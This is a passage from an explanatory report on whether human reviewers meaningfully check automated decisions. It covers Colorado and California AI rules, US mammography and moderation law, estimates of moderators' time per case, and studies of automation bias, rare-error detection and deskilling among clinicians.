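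In two of the draft's examples, a landlord relies on software and refuses to renew a tenant's lease. In the first, the tenant has evidence that investigators cleared him of some of the rental violations on his record. The software could not take this evidence into account, so the reviewer must consider it directly. In the second, the record is correct and spotless, which suggests that the software malfunctioned, so the reviewer must check the software. If the landlord can't fix it, someone must decide the case afresh from the tenant's evidence.

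The draft works very differently for a shopper who applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and is refused by the software. When she asks for a review, the reviewer checks whether the software worked properly, finds that it did and that her credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. The reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence "because the ADMT functioned as expected".

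This is hard to reconcile with the act, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. The store's reviewer examines the software and then accepts its answer. The draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and if the threshold is absolute, nothing in the shopper's file could change it. But the store chose the threshold, and on this reasoning a lender can prevent substantive review of a refusal by giving its reviewers no discretion to depart from the threshold, although the act requires them to have authority to override.

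The effect of human review on accuracy depends on why the software makes mistakes. Suppose it refuses 200 people who would have repaid, 10 of them because of malfunctions and the other 190 because their scores were too low. Even a careful reviewer who looks only for malfunctions can correct at most 10 of the 200 errors, or 5%. She will also rarely overturn a correct refusal, so the review is more than a rubber stamp and probably does slightly more good than harm.

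The outcome in the example is defensible because a store card is not a basic need, the shopper can apply elsewhere, and she gave the reviewer no new information. Under the same draft, a shopper who described unusual circumstances and attached evidence would have a stronger claim to a fuller review. A shopper whose credit file contained an error could have the error corrected and the decision run again. But both routes require the shopper to know what went wrong.

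### Objections and the xAI lawsuit

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking, technology and other groups asked Colorado's attorney general at a hearing on 26 October to reconsider the rules, citing possible conflicts with existing law and the short time to prepare. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published. He also wanted a narrower presumption, closer to the statute, and complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

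By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

The complaint about time is fair, because the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before they were due to apply. The objection to the presumption is weaker, because the deployer can rebut the presumption and nobody else has the necessary evidence. Still, the presumption starts once the deployer has looked at the output, whereas the statute requires the output to affect the outcome.

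Cost matters most to small organisations. Colorado's act has no size threshold, so a firm that makes a dozen covered decisions a year still needs a trained reviewer who is independent of the original decision-maker. The commercial reasonableness test takes size and cost into account, but a small firm must still gather the evidence to prove its case. For lenders, review does not delay shoppers whom the software approves at the checkout, because it follows a refusal.

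Lenders also have reason to worry that human review could lead to discrimination. A fixed cut-off treats two applicants with the same score alike, but a reviewer with discretion may approve one and reject the other, and federal law holds the lender responsible if race or sex explains the difference. Written reasons for each review would make such patterns easier to find. Whether reviewers in lending actually discriminate in this way is an empirical question.

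Nobody can enforce the act for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened weeks later, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement. The legislature has since replaced the 2024 law, but the suspension continues. Staney reported on 3 December that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the newly adopted rules were not yet final.

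Unlike the Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam, a refused applicant will not be able to sue under the act even after the suspension ends, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. He has also said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, though Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. A deployer with sham reviews therefore faces little immediate risk.

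### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they treat the human decision-maker very differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only software that a business uses to make a significant decision "without human involvement". A person counts as involved if three conditions hold:

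1. The person knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The person has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a credit analyst meets all three, the rules don't cover the software, and the applicant has no right under them to notice, an explanation or an appeal, even if the score weighed heavily in the decision. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* traces this narrow scope to critics of earlier drafts, who said the definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist people, and to Governor Gavin Newsom, who urged the regulator not to stifle the industry.

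| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Output materially influences the decision | Output makes the decision without human involvement |
| Effect of a person seeing the score | The law presumes that the score mattered, unless the deployer rebuts this | The rules do not apply if the person meets the three conditions |
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or use of personal data |
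| Human review | On request after an adverse decision, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out from automation or a human appeal, with exceptions |

California's test creates the same incentive as Article 22 to have a person review the score, and it does not mention review time either. An analyst who reads the whole file but always follows the score would appear to pass. Colorado's approach has the advantage that the applicant keeps her rights until the deployer has shown what its analyst did.

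The contrast matters less for consumer lending than it first appears, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), Colorado's act covers various kinds of data that California exempts. Colorado's rules, not California's, will therefore change how many lenders handle refusals.

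### Who may read a scan

American law protects the radiologist's role much more firmly, but through several rules written for different purposes. State licensing laws reserve the practice of medicine, which includes diagnosing disease from a scan, for licensed professionals. Software cannot hold a licence, so a hospital that let a program issue diagnoses alone would risk breaking these laws. The laws generally do not specify how a physician should read a scan or how much she may rely on software.

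The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Under the federal regulations, that physician needs a medical licence, specialist training and continuing education, and must interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years. The regulations do not require double reading, in which a second physician also interprets each mammogram.

They also require regular measurement of the reviewer's results, which none of the European laws described above does. At least once a year, each facility must analyse the outcomes of its mammograms for every interpreting physician, including the share of patients called back for more tests and the number of cancers found. A radiologist who approved everything the AI suggested would still have good figures if the AI was accurate, so the audit does not isolate what she adds. It could if facilities also recorded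 the AI's output and compared it with her decision and the eventual diagnosis.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, reinforces these duties through payment. It pays a physician for interpreting a hospital scan only if a written report goes into the patient's record. Its claims manual distinguishes a full interpretation from a quick review in the emergency department, so a note such as "fx-tibia" (a fractured shin bone) does not earn the separate interpretation fee. The report should cover the findings, relevant clinical issues and any earlier scans available for comparison. Because the rule applies to the report, a physician could meet it by signing one that software had drafted.

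The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls what medical software can be sold and for what purpose. It has typically authorised imaging AI as an aid to physicians. Detection software marks suspicious areas for the radiologist, and triage software moves urgent scans up the queue, but in both cases the radiologist still interprets the scan. These limits apply mainly to the manufacturer's product and claims, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

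Each rule has gaps. The 1992 mammography act does not cover chest X-rays, and Medicare's payment conditions do not apply to a clinic whose patients pay for their own care. But all of the rules would apply to a hospital that wanted software to clear normal mammograms with no physician involved. The mammography act would be the hardest obstacle, because neither the FDA nor a hospital can waive it.

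American law can accept a machine's reading of a medical image. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Medicare began paying for such automated examinations in 2021. Allowing the same for X-rays or CT scans would require an authorised product, a way to pay for it and acceptance under state licensing law. For mammograms, Congress would probably also have to amend the 1992 act.

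### Platforms and United States v. Wilson

No general American law requires a platform to have a person review its moderation decisions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what users post and for removing material in good faith. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed can be speech protected by the First Amendment, so a law dictating how platforms make those choices could face a constitutional challenge. Colorado's act avoids the issue by excluding content moderation from the decisions it covers.

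When platforms receive a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to do so within 48 hours. The act does not require a person to check the request first, and the short deadline gives platforms a reason to automate the work.

Federal law requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law does not require companies to search for such files, but many do. They compute a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, for each upload and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. A match can trigger a report without anyone at the company opening the uploaded file.

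The lack of human review caused a problem for prosecutors in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's system flagged four of Luke Wilson's email attachments because they matched images that a Google employee had previously viewed and classified. Google reported the attachments automatically, without anyone at the company opening them. A police investigator then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

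The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so police may usually repeat a private party's search if they don't go beyond it. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and other western states, held that the investigator had gone beyond Google's search. Google had reported only a general classification of the images, and he learned exactly what they showed by opening the files. The court ruled the search unconstitutional and vacated Wilson's federal conviction.

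Other courts have disagreed. A California appeal court had already upheld the same search in a separate state prosecution of Wilson, and the federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have accepted similar searches based on hash matches. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth on the limits of the private search in 2024, but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

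A company that operates nationwide therefore has a reason to ask a moderator to open the file before reporting it. The police can then view the same file without a warrant, and the case is less likely to fail later. If no one at the company has viewed the file, investigators can still use the report to ask a judge for a warrant, but that takes time when a child may be in danger. But reviewing files exposes the company's staff to deeply disturbing images, including some that other people have already identified.

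The moderator's task here differs from that of a credit analyst or radiologist because the legal benefit comes from her looking at the file, even if she agrees with the software every time. She may catch an occasional false match, but an override rate close to zero would not be a sign of failure. If she confirmed the match without opening the file, though, she would give the police no more than the software already had.

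Congress could not easily require companies to search users' files and have staff inspect the results, because defendants could then argue that the moderators were acting for the government. If a court agreed, the Fourth Amendment would apply to the company's search too. The police benefit from the moderator's review partly because the company does it voluntarily.

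## How much time a reviewer has for each case

A reviewer's average time per case depends on how long all the reviewers work and how many cases they handle between them.

Average time per case = (number of reviewers × productive hours each) ÷ number of cases

Suppose a platform employs 1,000 moderators, each with six productive hours a day after breaks, training and meetings. That gives them 6,000 hours a day, or 21.6 million seconds. If they receive two million items a day, they have an average of 10.8 seconds for each. To allow a minute per item, the platform would need about 5,600 moderators or would have to let software decide 82% of the items without human review.

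The same calculation can test a deployer's account of its reviews even when nobody has timed them. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, a period with about 40 working days. If the director had spent eight hours a day on these denials and nothing else, each would have received 9.5 seconds.

A short average review time limits how many cases reviewers can examine carefully, but it does not prove that every review is superficial. A moderator may clear obvious spam in two seconds and then spend three minutes on a video.

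### An estimate for TikTok

The largest platforms must report on their moderation in the EU every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these reports must cover moderators' qualifications and language skills. Platforms do not have to disclose how many hours moderators work or how many items each one handles, so any estimate of time per case requires assumptions.

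In the latest round, from August 2026, TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade site Social Media Today. People took part in the other 6.1 million or so removals. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU. If each worked 110 days in those six months, at six productive hours a day, they had 24 minutes per removal. The true figure must be far lower, because moderators also examine posts that they leave up, answer complaints and deal with reports of illegal content.

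The figures for the previous half-year allow a better estimate. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the first reports in the EU's standard format, which cover July to December 2025. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions that it took on its own initiative against content that broke its rules. Its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Global Dating Insights, another trade site. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the platforms' official figures, counts 15.4 million complaints to TikTok in the same period. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

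- TikTok's 3,674 moderators at the time worked full time, only on EU content, for 110 days of six productive hours.
- The 93.8% applies to all 258.7 million actions, which leaves 16 million that involved a person.
- A moderator decided every complaint.

TikTok's totals do not show how many posts moderators examined and left alone, so the table tries several values.

| Posts left up for each one acted on | Cases in the half-year | Average time per case |
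|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 million | 4 minutes 38 seconds |
| 4 | 96 million | 91 seconds |
| 9 | 176 million | 50 seconds |
| 19 | 336 million | 26 seconds |

Facebook's figures suggest which row is most realistic. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), users sent about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025. Meta reviewed them manually, applying the original decision to duplicates, and removed or restricted something in about 19% of cases, so roughly four notices failed for each one that succeeded. If TikTok's moderators find violations at a similar rate, they have about a minute and a half per case to view the content, apply the rules and record a decision. That would be enough for most comments but too short to watch all of a three-minute video at normal speed.

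This estimate is rough because it borrows a ratio from another platform and because TikTok's reported totals differ. Platforms must also submit their individual decisions to a public EU database, where TikTok's entries for the same half-year add up to 169.2 million own-initiative actions. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the two totals should in principle match. Using the lower database total raises the estimate from 91 to 129 seconds.

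The share that software decides alone matters even more. If that share rises from 94% to 97%, the number of decisions that involve a person halves. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million decisions by eight large platforms, found that they enforced the vast majority automatically, but some platforms' records are contradictory. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions as partly automated in its database entries, but its own report puts the share of solely automated ones very high. X recorded nearly all its decisions as made without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Any estimate of time per case for either company would therefore be unreliable.

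TikTok now has 41% fewer moderators than in the first half of 2024, when it had 6,354 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Removals rose from about 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025, *Digital Services Act*) to 104 million a year later, but the later total includes comments, which TikTok did not count before. Most comments take seconds to read, and software may handle nearly all of them, so the larger total does not show that each moderator has less time.

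### Moderators by language

A single average for a platform can also hide differences between languages, because a moderator who reads only German cannot help with a backlog in Polish. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages in the first half of 2025, shared between Facebook and Instagram. Of these, 5,199 worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and those teams also cover content from outside Europe. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handled material that needs no language skills, such as nudity.

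It is therefore hard to say how much reviewer time Meta devotes to the EU as a whole. Languages spoken mainly in one or two European countries are easier to compare. The table compares the number of reviewers for each of these languages with the number of monthly Facebook users in the country where most of its European speakers live.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in main country | Users per reviewer |
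|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 32.9 million | 52,000 |
| Czech | 87 | 6.6 million | 76,000 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 |

If users in each country generated the same number of cases, a Polish reviewer would have less than a third of the time per case that a German reviewer has. The numbers probably differ. Germans may report more posts, and Meta's software may settle a different share of cases in each language. But those differences would have to be large to cancel out a gap this size.

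For the smallest languages, waiting time is a bigger problem than the average time per case. Even if their shifts never overlapped, three Latvian reviewers on 40-hour weeks would leave nobody on duty for 48 of the week's 168 hours. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. TikTok had more people for some small languages. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a brief by a network of groups that monitor online hate, lists 22 for Latvian in the second half of 2024, but only 15 for Danish.

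Adding up such tables can overstate the size of a platform's staff, because a moderator who knows three languages may be counted three times. X even reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Meta's numbers have also fallen since 2025. Social Media Today reports a drop from about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 to about 5,900 in August.

### Quotas, quality scores and distressing material

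A quota fixes the time per case in advance. A manager who expects 400 decisions from six productive hours allows 54 seconds for each, even if a video is longer than that. Platforms don't have to disclose quotas in their EU reports, so outsiders usually have to work from totals, as above. They can't tell from totals whether a moderator works quickly by choice or because she would lose her job if she slowed down.

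Many employers set targets for speed and also score quality. Meta says it audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers and measures them against its "expectations for policy enforcement". Some check like this is necessary, because a company that counted only speed would get careless work. But an audit measures agreement with an expected answer, which can be wrong. A moderator who recognises that an apparent slur is a joke among friends may lose points if the auditor reads it literally.

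A score of this kind can reward rubber-stamping. If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, a moderator who corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of its correct outputs reduces the error rate to 1.49%. Auditors who always know the right answer would give her a score of 98.51%, and a colleague who approves everything 98%. But if the auditors agree with the machine in half of the cases where it is wrong, the colleague's score rises to 99%. The moderator's stays at 98.51%, provided those cases are no harder or easier for her than the rest, because the auditors mark down some of her good corrections and excuse an equal number of her misses. An employer with a pass mark of 98.75% would then discipline the moderator, even though she reduces errors, and keep the colleague who approves everything.

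The numbers in this example are invented, and the problem disappears if auditors judge each case without seeing the machine's output or repeating its mistakes. But the problem can extend beyond the moderator's own job, because Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers. When a hurried moderator approves a wrong removal, the classifier may learn to treat it as correct.

Distressing material makes a fixed quota harder to meet. Meta acknowledges that reviewers may have to look at graphic content, and it requires its contractors to provide psychological support, including individual and group sessions. If the moderators in the opening example each spent half an hour of their productive time in counselling, and the same two million items arrived, the average time per item would fall from 10.8 to 9.9 seconds. An employer that offers support without reducing the quota therefore leaves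 reviewers less time for each case.

A tired or upset moderator probably makes more mistakes, especially late in a shift. Meta does not publish reviewers' error rates by hour of the shift or by type of material, so we can't tell from its figures how large the effect is. A platform that already audits random samples could measure it with little extra work by recording when in the shift the moderator made each decision.

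### Radiologists' reading lists

An American radiologist, unlike a moderator, cannot leave most of her mammograms to software. Federal mammography rules require her to read at least 960 every two years, or only about nine a week. The minimum is meant to keep physicians in practice, and the rules set no maximum.

Suppose a radiologist has four hours for a list of 80 screening mammograms. She has three minutes to read each one, compare it with any earlier images and write the report. If the hospital buys AI and doubles the list, she has 90 seconds. That might be fine if the AI halves the work, perhaps by drafting reports on normal scans. If it saves her only 30 seconds per scan, she has to make up the other minute by looking less carefully or working late. Counting scans can also understate the load, since a CT scan may contain hundreds of images, while a mammogram usually has four.

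An experienced radiologist may be both faster and more accurate than a beginner, and a specialist may read slowly because colleagues send her the difficult scans. Comparing fast radiologists with slow ones is therefore a poor way to measure how time pressure affects accuracy. A better study would have the same radiologists read comparable scans at their usual pace and at a faster one, and count the findings they missed at each pace.

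American mammography facilities could also use their yearly audits of physicians to study whether reading time affects cancer detection, if they recorded the time spent on each scan. They would need to pool results from many radiologists, because one radiologist's figures would rarely be enough. If five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees about ten cancers, so one extra miss lowers her detection rate by ten percentage points.

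### Review of every case or only on request

Platforms have much more time for each review when they review only the decisions that users complain about. If TikTok's moderators had spent the second half of 2025 doing nothing but reviewing its 258.7 million actions, they would have had 34 seconds for each. They would have had more than nine minutes per case if they had handled only the 15.4 million complaints.

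The difference arises because few people complain. Dividing Maynard's complaint totals by the own-initiative actions in the companies' reports gives about six complaints per 100 actions for TikTok in that half-year, about seven for Facebook and Instagram together, and about nine for YouTube. These ratios are approximate, because some complaints concern earlier decisions or come from users who wanted someone else's post removed. They are still close to the 5% of patients Cigna expected to appeal.

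Complaint rates vary widely by type of content. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, Meta received 36 complaints per 100 removals of violent or graphic content and 23 per 100 removals for bullying, but fewer than four for spam and between one and two for Marketplace items. A low rate is no cause for concern when the senders are spam bots, but it is more worrying when people never learn of the decision or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble, and the rate alone doesn't show which is the case.

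The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the second half of 2025, users took only 14,989 disputes to independent settlement bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the largest services decided. Platforms may also suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints, and they did so 1.65 million times in that half-year, mostly at YouTube. This saves reviewers' time, but if YouTube judges complaints hastily, it will also suspend some people with valid ones.

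Meta's median time for deciding complaints on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, but this includes the wait in the queue, so it does not show how long anyone worked on each complaint. A moderator could have spent ten seconds or 30 minutes on a typical one.

Consumer lenders generally do not publish how many refused applicants ask for a person to reconsider, how many get a reconsideration or how long it takes, and the laws described above do not require them to. The EU's right to human intervention in credit assessments is weeks old, and Colorado's has not yet taken effect. Colorado's law will limit the applicant's wait to 45 days, but a lender could meet that limit with a one-minute review.

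The identity at least shows how many analysts the right could require. Consider a lender that refuses 100,000 applications a year and spends 30 minutes on each review. If 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review, the lender needs 2,500 hours of work, or about two analysts with 1,320 productive hours each. If the law required a review of every refusal, it would need 38 analysts. With only two, each review would get 95 seconds instead of 30 minutes.

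## Whether reviewers notice when the machine is wrong

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss the machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how often radiologists do this. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a simulation presented as a new AI system. For each mammogram, it suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

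| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the detection rate, *d*. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives the false override rate, *f*, which is about 18% to 20%. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer reduces errors only if *d* is more than 2.3 times *f*. Only the very experienced radiologists exceeded that ratio, but only slightly. At these rates, they would grade about 29% of the 40 mammograms wrongly, compared with 30% for someone who accepted every suggestion and 38% for the inexperienced radiologists.

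Some of those wrong grades would not have changed a patient's care, since BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both lead to routine screening. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder to grade, that would explain part of the gap between the columns, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

### Four causes of missed errors

The radiologists' behaviour looks like automation bias, which can cause two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, follows earlier research in defining an error of *commission* as following a wrong instruction, and an error of *omission* as overlooking a problem that the machine failed to flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she calls a healthy woman back because the AI marked a harmless spot, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the AI left it unmarked.

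Reviewers' attention can also lapse. People who watch for a rare signal get worse at spotting it the longer they watch, and people who supervise a reliable system check it less as its failures become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research on both patterns, including Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency. The decline in checking is partly reasonable, because checking a reliable system takes effort and seldom finds an error.

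Even without a machine involved, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

The last cause is loss of skill. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of automation" (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes the skill they need to do it.

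| Cause | What it would look like in data |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer judges a case correctly alone, but wrongly after seeing the machine's wrong output |
| Fading attention | Reviews get shorter and the detection rate falls late in a shift or after a long run of correct outputs |
| Prevalence effect | The reviewer misses more of the same errors when they are scattered among more correct cases |
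| Loss of skill | The reviewer does worse without the machine than she did before her employer introduced it |

A deployer's ordinary records rarely show why a reviewer missed an error. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI left unmarked, she may have trusted the AI, lost concentration, stopped expecting tumours or forgotten what a faint one looks like. A change that helps with one of these causes may do nothing for another. More frequent breaks, for example, might restore her attention but would not bring back a lost skill.

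### Heart sounds from a failing AI

Dratsch's simulated AI made errors at a steady rate after its perfect start. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI keeps getting worse. The researchers recruited 48 people they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and zero for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

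Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Requiring people to answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which is meant to make them think before the machine can influence them.

Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI got all of the last ten wrong, so 58% is also the rate at which participants detected its errors there. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of the last ten right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. With only 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support relying on answering first as a safeguard.

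Participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness and harder recordings are poor explanations for the fall in accuracy. On the last ten recordings, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants whose first answer was right always disagreed with it. The group's final answers were less accurate than its first ones, so some participants must have given up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one, which is characteristic of automation bias.

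Participants also became less confident in their first answers, though those answers had not got worse, and their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

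Whether the participants' oversight worked depends on what their results are compared with. On the first ten recordings, they did worse than the AI alone, which got 90% right. On the other 30, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. A hospital that compared its physicians only with the AI would conclude that the physicians were a useful safeguard in the very cases where the AI was making their diagnoses worse.

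A real malfunction might affect only some patients or come and go, which would probably make it harder to notice than an AI that fails completely within 40 recordings. But a physician at work can examine the patient, look at other test results or ask a colleague, which the participants could not do.

### Knee scans read with and without AI

Another experiment had more favourable results. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan once with AI and once without, in random order, with two weeks between the rounds. This *crossover* design shows how the same clinician would have read the same scan without AI. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it.

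The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 assisted readings. In those readings, the clinicians reached the right diagnosis about 67% of the time, compared with 77% when they had read the same scans alone, so the AI's errors made them somewhat less accurate. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone was wrong with the AI, and these made up 45.5% of all mistakes in the assisted round. But in 833 readings, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis with the AI's help.

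When the AI was right, the clinicians departed from it less than 1% of the time. Their *d* was therefore about 100 times their *f*, and with a machine that errs in 9% of cases, review improves accuracy if the ratio is above about 10. These reviewers greatly improved on the machine's accuracy, whereas most of Dratsch's radiologists reduced it. The task is probably part of the reason. Whether a ligament has torn is a more clear-cut question than which of several grades a mammogram deserves, so a clinician has a stronger basis for disagreeing with the machine.

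The clinicians also read faster with the AI, taking 9.4 seconds per scan on average instead of 14. Orthopaedic clinicians without training in sports medicine nearly halved their time, from 16.1 seconds to 8.9, while the sports medicine experts hardly changed theirs. Fading attention and good advice would both shorten reading times, so an employer who sees review times fall after introducing AI cannot tell from the times alone whether reviewers have become careless.

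Asking reviewers would not settle whether they notice when the machine is wrong. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

### Rare errors

In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Haste may explain part of the increase. When searchers in a later laboratory study could correct their last answer, they caught mistakes of this kind, which suggests that they had seen the target but responded too quickly.

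The effect also seems to occur in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a special session, where half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in routine work and 12% in the special session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. A special session also differs from a working day in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Automation bias doesn't explain any of it, because no AI was involved.

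The rare target that a mandated reviewer must find is the machine's error. If an AI marks nine in ten cancers, a radiologist who sees about ten cancers among 2,000 mammograms a year would see only about one that the AI missed. A better AI would make such cases even rarer.

A particular kind of error can also be rarer than the overall error rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A moderator might learn to recognise a classifier's usual mistakes, such as removing news footage as violent content, and still overlook an unusual one.

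Adding reviewers does not always help, because the rarity of what they are looking for affects them all in the same way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. When 25% or more of the cells were cancerous, voting reduced misses.

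The students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so rarity lowers both *d* and *f* in the arithmetic above. The prevalence effect is therefore partly a shift towards answering "nothing wrong here". A reviewer who makes that shift will override the machine less often, but has not necessarily stopped looking. The shift is hard to reverse. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

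### Skills lost through disuse

The best-known evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks through a camera for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, puts the total at 1,443 unassisted examinations.

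The endoscopists were still using the AI in other examinations during the same months, so the study cannot show what happens after clinics withdraw it. The researchers also did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

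| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

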